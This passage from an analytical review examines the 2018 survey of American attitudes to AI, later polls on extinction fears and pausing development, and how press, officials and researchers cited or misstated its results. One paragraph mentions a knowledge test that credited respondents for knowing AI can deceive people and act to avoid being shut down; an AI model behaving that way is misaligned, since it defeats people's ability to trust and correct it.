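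Their assumption sets the last term to zero, which leaves 0.45 = 0.54 × P(harm if HLMI).

Respondents had little reason to make that assumption. The AI risk covered widespread harm to people, the economy or the environment from any kind of AI, and elsewhere in the survey they thought AI-assisted surveillance and cyber attacks likely to affect many people within ten years. The implied risk with HLMI falls to 66% if they saw a 20% chance of harm without it, and to 49% if they saw a 40% chance, in which case HLMI makes little difference to the risk.

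The calculation also depends on taking the percentages literally. Zhang and Dafoe had just warned against this, because the 15 likelihoods add up to about eight global risks occurring within a decade. They suspected that people had centred their answers on the middle option, 40–60%, which would badly distort a ratio. Someone who had no idea and chose the middle option for both harm from AI and HLMI would appear certain that HLMI causes harm, because 50% divided by 50% is 100%.

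Respondents on average rated the impact of AI's harmful consequences between "moderate" and "severe", so the 45% does not refer to a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Even if the arithmetic were sound, the 80% would not be a risk of extinction or anything close to it.

Zhang and Dafoe present the figure as conditional on their assumption and call for further work on these beliefs. The survey's data allow a simple test of the assumption. Anyone who gave harm from AI a higher probability than HLMI by 2028 must have expected some harm without HLMI, so counting these people among the 573 who rated the AI risk would show how often the assumption fails.

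### Fear of extinction in later polls

Dreksler and colleagues distinguish what people think about something from how they feel about it and how they act. On extinction, these differ widely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. People who thought extinction likely were therefore hardly more inclined than others to prioritize AI (roughly 7% compared with 5%).

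More people report concern when the question describes the risk in weaker terms. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. When the September Quinnipiac University Poll asked about AI that "could potentially threaten human survival", 73% were concerned, and just over half of that group were very concerned.

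Asking people how concerned they are about an outcome doesn't measure how probable they think it is. YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". A comment on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this question is ambiguous. Some people may answer according to how probable they think extinction is, while others may say they are very concerned because it would be so terrible.

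The repeated question is more useful for tracking changes over time. When YouGov asked it of 20,810 adults in 2023, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. The combined 46% fell to 37% by March 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), and YouGov (2025) found that it rose again later that year. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals grew from 42% in 2023 to 61% by 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

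### Slowing down or stopping

The 2018 question about high-level machine intelligence let people support its development, oppose it or do neither. Many later polls add a conditional answer, usually that the technology must first be proven safe, and a large share of the public chooses it.

The Bryson Gillette survey, conducted in autumn 2025 and published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, covered two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Nobody should ever develop it, according to 17% of respondents, while 40% said that development should wait until it was proven safe and controllable. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The share who said never was 30%, and 64% said either never or not until it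 was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

Expert-level AI is the closer match to HLMI, and 17% rejected it outright, compared with the 27% who opposed HLMI in 2018. Opposition may not have shrunk, though, because some of the 2018 opponents might have accepted HLMI with proof of safety if the 2018 survey had offered that answer.

The same survey found that 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The figure was 79% among people who scored high on a test of what AI can already do and 48% among low scorers. Bryson Gillette concludes that people who know more about AI recognise its risks more readily. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People already worried about AI may have been more likely to give those answers, which would explain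 part of the link between knowledge and concern.

Most people seem to prefer slowing AI development to stopping it. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, 47% chose slowing development, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Even so, 64% in the Bryson Gillette survey supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. Those respondents judged the pause on its own, without a slowdown as an alternative.

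In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. When voters had to choose between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. In a separate question that offered no alternative, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it.

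## How the survey was used in arguments about AI policy

Journalists began using the survey within days of its release in January 2019, and researchers have cited it ever since. Governments seem to have used it much less. Several early citations misstated what the survey had asked, usually in a way that made the results sound more decisive.

### Press coverage

GovAI names Bloomberg, Vox, Axios and *MIT Technology Review* as outlets that covered the report. Karen Hao reported in *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it* (*MIT Technology Review*, 10 January 2019) that Americans overwhelmingly agreed that AI should be regulated. She based this on the 82% who agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management. Hao described that result accurately later in the article, but the survey had no question on whether AI in general should be regulated.

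The second half of the headline is based on the finding that no organisation had the confidence of more than about half of respondents. That doesn't mean most people trusted nobody. If half the country trusted only companies and the other half trusted only the government, no institution would get above 50%, even though everybody trusted someone. Each respondent rated five organisations on each list, so the survey data could show how many people had no confidence in any of their five. The report gives the results separately for each organisation, so readers can't calculate that number from it.

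The article's original subheading said that the public expected AI to do more harm than good. By 14 January, when FOPL, a federation of Ontario libraries, reposted the article, the subheading referred to "human-level AI". This was closer to the survey, which had asked about harm and benefit to humanity only for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but it still attributed to the public a view held by about a third of respondents.

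Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019) correctly reported that 41% supported developing AI, but described the rest as "a lot of other people opposing it". Only 22% opposed it, and nearly 40% took no side or didn't know. Axios more accurately reported that women, poorer people and people without a degree were less supportive. It saw this as an "accountability gap", because AI is built mostly by rich, educated men, who may not know what other people want from it.

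Dafoe told both Axios and Hao that developing AI without a broad consensus could provoke a political backlash. The survey supports his premise that there was no broad consensus, since fewer than half of respondents supported developing it. The questionnaire did not cover whether the others would join a backlash.

Kelsey Piper, who wrote about the survey for Vox, discussed it in Marketplace's *Will AI help humanity?* (2019). Piper described widespread scepticism about whether existing AI systems were helping. The closest question in the survey asked about developing AI, and supporters outnumbered opponents by nearly two to one. Piper also said that many members of the public had mentioned job losses. But respondents had rated a list of problems written by the researchers, and technological unemployment came second to last for importance. About half of respondents did, however, expect AI to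 destroy more jobs than it created.

The most consequential error concerned trust. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* correctly reported that Americans most trusted university researchers (50%) and the military (49%) to develop AI. It then gave the same two percentages for who should manage AI, although neither group was an option in that question. A reader would conclude that Americans wanted the military to oversee AI, although nobody had asked them about that.

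The report probably contributed to this mistake. Its executive summary, by GovAI, ranks organisations in a single list by trust "to develop and manage" AI. Only a footnote explains that respondents answered separate questions about developing and managing AI, and that the summary combines the results.

Statista's *Attitudes of Americans towards AI* was the most pessimistic account and opened with robots taking over. It accurately reported the shares of people expecting good and bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence, but it also wrote that Americans ranked "the AI apocalypse" as more catastrophic than failing to address climate change. The survey item was about harmful consequences of AI, not an apocalypse, and its average impact rating was 2.29 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.25 for failing to address climate change. Only 573 people rated AI, so the margin of error on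 that rating alone is about twice the 0.04-point gap.

### Officials and researchers

Official bodies made little use of the survey. Futurium, a platform of the European Commission, lists the report together with Zhang and Dafoe's advice to interpret it with caution. A reader named Norbert Jastroch commented there that the trust results showed "a remarkable level of uncertainty", which people working on trusted AI in the EU should bear in mind. The SME Finance Forum, a network for small-business finance, also lists the report but draws no policy conclusion from it.

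AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, part of an annual series of data on AI, had a chapter called "Public Perception" where the survey's results would have fit, but the chapter's headings were central banks, government, corporations, and web search and global news. The data on central banks, for example, tracked how often 14 of them mentioned AI in their communications.

One likely reason for officials' lack of interest is that the survey included no questions about specific bills, budgets or agencies, so a legislator seeking support for a particular measure would have found little to quote. By 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI a bigger political issue, newer polls included questions about licences, audits and a federal regulator.

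Researchers used the survey more, mainly as a baseline. GovAI repeated the question about whether AI should be carefully managed in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues compared the public's answers with those of machine-learning researchers. Later reports of the survey's results differ slightly, but not enough to change the conclusion. In a paper for Brookings, Zhang reported 84% agreement that AI should be carefully managed, which is the figure for people who read only about AI. Dreksler and colleagues gave 83% for the same survey in their 2023 post.

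GovAI's January 2025 review of public attitudes contains a more substantial error. Dreksler and colleagues write that respondents in 2018 gave similar answers about which applications use the technology whether the question referred to AI, robots or both. This merges two experiments. Those terms made little difference to whether respondents agreed that the technology needs careful management. The question about products used other terms, and the choice of term affected the answers a good deal.

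### Careful management as a mandate

The simplest policy argument is that legislators have a mandate to regulate AI. Its premises are that most Americans say AI requires careful management, that careful management requires legislation, and that a democratic government should do what such a large majority wants.

Hao's article goes from the first premise to the conclusion in a single sentence. The AI Policy Institute made a similar argument from its own YouGov poll in 2023, writing in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* that the results demonstrate that policymakers need to legislate. Dreksler and colleagues were more careful that year. They wrote that developers, policymakers and others needed to work out "what kind of management or regulation" would satisfy the consensus, which leaves open whether the answer is a law.

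The premise about legislation is the weak one, because people who want companies to manage AI themselves can also agree with the statement. The 2018 survey can't show whether Americans wanted legislation, but later polls can. According to the 2025 review by Dreksler and colleagues, a survey by Gillespie and others found that the share of Americans who thought AI regulation was needed rose from 57% in 2020 to 66% in 2022. In July 2023, YouGov and the AI Policy Institute gave American voters a short argument for government regulation and another for self-regulation, then asked them to choose. Government regulation was chosen by 57% and self-regulation by 18%, while 26% were unsure.

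A majority of Americans probably supports some government regulation of AI, and those polls are the ones to cite as evidence of a mandate. But a mandate for "some regulation" doesn't settle which bill a legislator should vote for. Zhang made this point in *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation* (Brookings, December 2019), which examines three uses of AI that the public disagreed about.

Preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties ranked first among the 13 governance challenges in 2018. Yet in a Pew survey that Zhang cites, 56% of American adults trusted the police to use facial recognition. Trust was lower among people under 30, Black Americans and Democrats. Zhang concluded that federal regulation would be difficult but that cities and states could act where opposition was stronger. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, had already banned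 police use of the technology. A poll for the American Civil Liberties Union found that 79% of Massachusetts voters supported a moratorium on government use.

The contrast between 56% and 79% is weaker evidence about Massachusetts than it seems, because the questions differ. A person can trust the police with a technology and still want them to wait until there are rules for it. In addition, an organisation campaigning for a moratorium paid for the Massachusetts poll. Zhang acknowledges that little polling existed below the national level.

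Later figures in the 2025 review suggest that people can support a use of AI and still want limits on it. In a Pew survey of November 2021, 46% thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad, but 70% said that a match should not be enough by itself to justify an arrest. This looks very much like a demand for careful management of this use, and it supports rules of evidence rather than a ban.

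**Social media algorithms.** About half of Americans (51%) wanted more regulation of technology companies, according to another Pew survey in Zhang's paper, but the parties wanted it for different reasons. Democrats mostly wanted to stop digital manipulation and protect consumers' privacy, while Republicans objected to alleged bias against conservatives. Among Republicans, 54% thought it very likely that platforms censored political viewpoints, compared with 20% of Democrats. Agreement that someone should manage these algorithms doesn't settle which concern a law should address, and a law that addresses one party's concern could easily make the other's worse. For instance, if platforms remove more false content, people who already suspect censorship will see that as more censorship.

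**Lethal autonomous weapons.** A slim majority of Americans opposed fully autonomous weapons in 2019, though opposition had grown by seven percentage points in a year. Zhang notes that support rises when people learn that other countries or armed groups are developing these weapons. Zhang also cites the arms-race experiment as evidence that explaining the security risks can reduce support for military AI. In that experiment, one text warning of the risks reduced support slightly, but another with the same warning had no detectable effect.

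On weapons, Zhang suggests that campaigners might achieve more by mobilising machine-learning researchers than by persuading the public, because researchers build the key components and many had already signed a pledge calling for a ban. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had shown how much influence engineers could have. If Zhang is right, the opinions of a few thousand specialists can affect policy more than agreement among four-fifths of the public.

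The three cases show that majorities shrink or split when a question specifies a use, a user and a rule. This does not refute the argument for regulation, but it means a legislator needs evidence about the particular measure. Even recent polls often lack such evidence. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports broad agreement across parties on the need for regulation, but adds that the survey cannot show exactly what people want done.

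### Distrust as a case for new bodies

Others used the survey's confidence ratings to argue that the country should create a new or independent body to oversee AI. Neither companies nor the government had the confidence of most Americans to manage it. They reasoned that people will not accept decisions about a powerful technology from an overseer they do not trust, and that a new or independent body would have more of the public's trust.

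Sargent and colleagues, whose RAND survey found considerable interest in partnerships between institutions, come closest to making this argument in full. They observe that people have proposed many frameworks for overseeing AI but paid little attention to whom the public would trust to do it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, bases her argument on distrust of companies. In *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, she argues that a decade of crises caused by technology has taught people that self-regulation doesn't work. The institute called its proposal "Zero Trust AI Governance".

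Opponents of regulation can also cite these low ratings, since respondents had even less confidence in the federal government to manage AI than in technology companies. A new agency would get its powers, money and leaders from that government. According to a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 63% of Americans thought in 2023 that government regulators did not understand emerging technologies well enough to regulate them effectively. Opponents can argue that a regulator the public considers incompetent would add costs and fail to increase trust.

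This objection has some force against giving broad powers to an existing department. It is much weaker as a defence of self-regulation, because people can distrust government, including Congress, without wanting companies to write their own rules. In another poll from July 2023, included in the 2025 review, 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate their own industry.

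In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its AI systems, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% thought private technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products, even when the government disagrees. It also reports that 53% thought companies should have the right to keep their AI out of applications such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

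Respondents seem to have wanted companies to restrain the government in this case, much as other polls show the public wanting the government to restrain companies. Both results fit a public that would rather have several institutions check one another than let any one of them decide alone. Supporting a company's refusal to supply a customer is different from trusting that company to supervise itself.

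The argument's third premise, that the public would trust a new body, has less evidence than the other two. An October 2023 survey in the 2025 review found that 73% of Americans wanted independent experts to test powerful AI, while 7% disagreed. But "independent experts" is an appealing description, not a specific body with a name, budget and record. In 2018, respondents had more confidence in "tech companies" than in any company the survey named, and confidence in independent experts could similarly fall once the public learned who had appointed them. The Partnership on AI, an existing organisation of roughly the recommended type, had the confidence of 39% of respondents, and 19% had no opinion of it. New bodies usually begin in that position. The survey can justify designing an institution to earn trust, but not assuming that the public will trust it from the start.

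### Two opposite lessons about catastrophic risk

Many people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe wanted to know whether the public would support action against it. The results of the 2018 survey supported two incompatible answers.

Stein-Perlman (2023) argues in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, an article for AI Impacts, that political action is possible because the public is already worried about AI and supports regulating it. On this view, the main challenge is helping officials and other decision-makers understand the problem and act well, not "making people care enough about AI to act at all".

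Stein-Perlman accurately cites the 2018 survey as evidence of public concern about privacy, surveillance and cyberattacks. These harms fall far short of human extinction, and the article relies on a Monmouth University poll for evidence of that fear. In January 2023, 55% of Americans told Monmouth that AI could eventually pose an existential threat, up from 44% in 2015. Stein-Perlman notes that Monmouth's definition of AI, which mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves", may have made respondents more negative. The article also supports its conclusion with conversations with Uber drivers, who are a flawed sample too.

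Others cite the 12% of respondents who expected HLMI to be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction, as evidence that part of the public would support action. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same respondents gave accidents that could kill a tenth of humanity the lowest importance rating of all 13 governance challenges.

Zhang and Dafoe concluded that the public underestimates the danger of AI. The public ranked AI low among global risks, while some experts, who presumably knew more, ranked it higher. Zhang and Dafoe therefore saw the gap as an opportunity for public education. Zhang also said in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that AI experts think about critical systems failures much more than the general public does.

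Apart from the problems with comparing the two groups, this argument assumes that information would close the gap, which research on climate policy gives reason to doubt. Dreksler and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Bergquist and others of 89 datasets, which found that support for climate policies depended mostly on whether people thought the policies were fair and effective. Knowledge about climate change was only weakly related to support. If AI is similar, explaining convincingly who would pay for regulation and whether it would work might build more support for it than explaining how an AI system could cause a disaster.

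"Informing the public" can also mean different things. In the interview, Zhang said that messages about the scientific consensus had worked well on climate change, and suggested that AI researchers could use effective messages to help people trust AI more. The proposed education thus included both efforts that would make people more worried about AI and efforts that would make them more comfortable with it. These are compatible if people are, for example, too relaxed about future systems and too suspicious of translation software, but an education programme then needs to specify which beliefs it means to correct. The 2025 review found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can be more concerned about certain risks.

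The survey asked the same 2,000 people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with no time limit and about global risks over only ten years. A respondent could therefore consistently say that very advanced AI would be terrible and that a flood was the more likely danger before 2028. Campaigners who cite only the HLMI answer will think the public needs much less persuading than those who cite only the answer about global risks.

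### How much AI matters to voters

Which of these arguments is closer to the truth depends largely on how much people care about AI compared with other political issues. The 2018 survey did not measure this. Respondents rated AI against other global risks, but not against the cost of living, health care or immigration.

In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that they had still not seen enough research on how people weigh AI policy against other political issues, or on how their attitudes turn into political behaviour. Their review draws on a database of 189 surveys of public opinion on AI. In that database, 88% of the questions are about what people know or think about AI, 7% about what they do and 4% about what they feel.

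Evidence from 2026 suggests that many voters who fear AI don't treat it as a political priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% of registered voters put AI among their two most important issues, while far more thought it likely to cause human extinction. This result casts doubt on both of the lessons above. Widespread fear doesn't make action easy, because a candidate has little to gain from voters who fear AI but vote on other issues. Information about the risk may not help much either, because people who already thought extinction likely were hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority.

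Even the 6% don't necessarily support safety rules. A voter may put AI at the top of the list because of job losses, electricity prices or a wish to beat China. Fear also doesn't determine which remedy people want. Dreksler and colleagues report a study of eight European countries in which workers who feared automation were more likely to support longer unemployment benefits, but not more likely to support policies such as retraining.

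An issue that ranks low in a national poll can still become important to people quickly once a technology harms someone they know. Zhang gives the example of British students who protested in 2020 against an algorithm that predicted their exam grades and disadvantaged those from poorer backgrounds. Officials threw out the grades. Few of those students would have named algorithms as a major political issue a year earlier. Voters have also rejected technologies in referendums. Austria voted against nuclear power in 1978 and Italy did so in 2011, while Switzerland voted in 2017 to phase it out.

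In these cases, people had a specific decision to oppose and a way to oppose it, which surveys about AI in general don't offer. A poll finding that most people would like AI development to be safer is a poor guide to whether they will act, but a plan to use AI in a school, a hospital or a police department gives them something to act on. Zhang used similar reasoning to argue that facial recognition would be regulated locally first.

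### Whether respondents had opinions at all

All four arguments assume that respondents actually held the opinions they gave. An old objection is that many people, when asked about an unfamiliar subject, form an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind. The political scientist John Zaller developed a well-known version of this view in 1992, in which people answer by averaging the considerations that are on their minds at that moment.

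There is good evidence that people answer questions they can't know much about. The polling firm Ipsos regularly includes an invented politician in its polls, and in 2022, according to the 2025 review, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about the candidate. AI was unfamiliar in 2018. Calice and colleagues described their own sample's views of AI as mixed, and attributed this partly to unfamiliarity with the technology. The 2018 survey did at least let people answer "I don't know", an option offered in only 11% of the questions in the review's database.

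One reply is that other researchers got similar results when they asked again. Excluding "don't know" answers, support for AI was about the same in 2020 as in 2018, and the differences by education and income reappeared. Random answers could not have produced those differences. But overall support can stay the same even when many people change their answers. If 2,000 people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin in 2018 and again in 2023, about half would say yes each time, but about half would have changed their answer.

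Distinguishing the two requires surveying the same people more than once. When GovAI repeated its question in 2023, YouGov re-contacted 775 respondents from 2018, and Dreksler and colleagues planned to examine how their views had changed. If most of them answered the same way five years later, the opinions were reasonably firm, but if many had switched sides in both directions while the total stayed the same, Zaller's description would fit better.

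A second reply is that the 2018 majority for careful management persisted as Americans became more familiar with AI. Between 2018 and 2023 millions of them tried ChatGPT or read about it, and the share without an opinion on the statement fell by six points while agreement rose. Greater familiarity might have overturned the majority if the 2018 answers had been accidental. However, the statement's wording favours agreement at any level of knowledge, so the rise is only limited evidence that those answers reflected real opinions.

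An experiment in the survey also counts against the idea that respondents simply repeated the last thing they had read. Four different news articles about an arms race produced nearly the same views on military spending. If people had made up their answers entirely from the text in front of them, those views should have differed clearly. The articles were short and similar, and all began with the same alarming paragraph, so the result doesn't rule out that stronger material would have changed people's views.

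People who had never thought about AI could still draw on their general attitudes to new technology, big companies or the government, so their answers were probably more than noise but less than considered judgments. Those attitudes are fairly durable and help predict how people will react when a new system arrives. They are much less useful for predicting whether the same people would support a licensing law after hearing what it cost.

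Zhang also argues that the public deserves a say. Companies, governments, think tanks and universities have written most of the ethical principles for AI, with little input from the people the principles are supposed to protect. Surveys can reveal worries that those groups have overlooked. This is a reason to ask people even when their views are unsettled, though not to treat their first answers as instructions. If the purpose is to give people a voice, it makes sense to let them learn and argue before they answer, as deliberative methods do. The 2025 review discusses these methods alongside surveys and warns that surveys have limits as a form of participation.

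The objection also applies to some survey questions more than others. Respondents had years of experience with Facebook before they rated it, but few can have had a prior opinion on "value alignment", which Zhang called an abstract concept that the survey had to define for them. Zhang was surprised by how important respondents considered it, although it takes no technical knowledge to favour safe and trustworthy AI.
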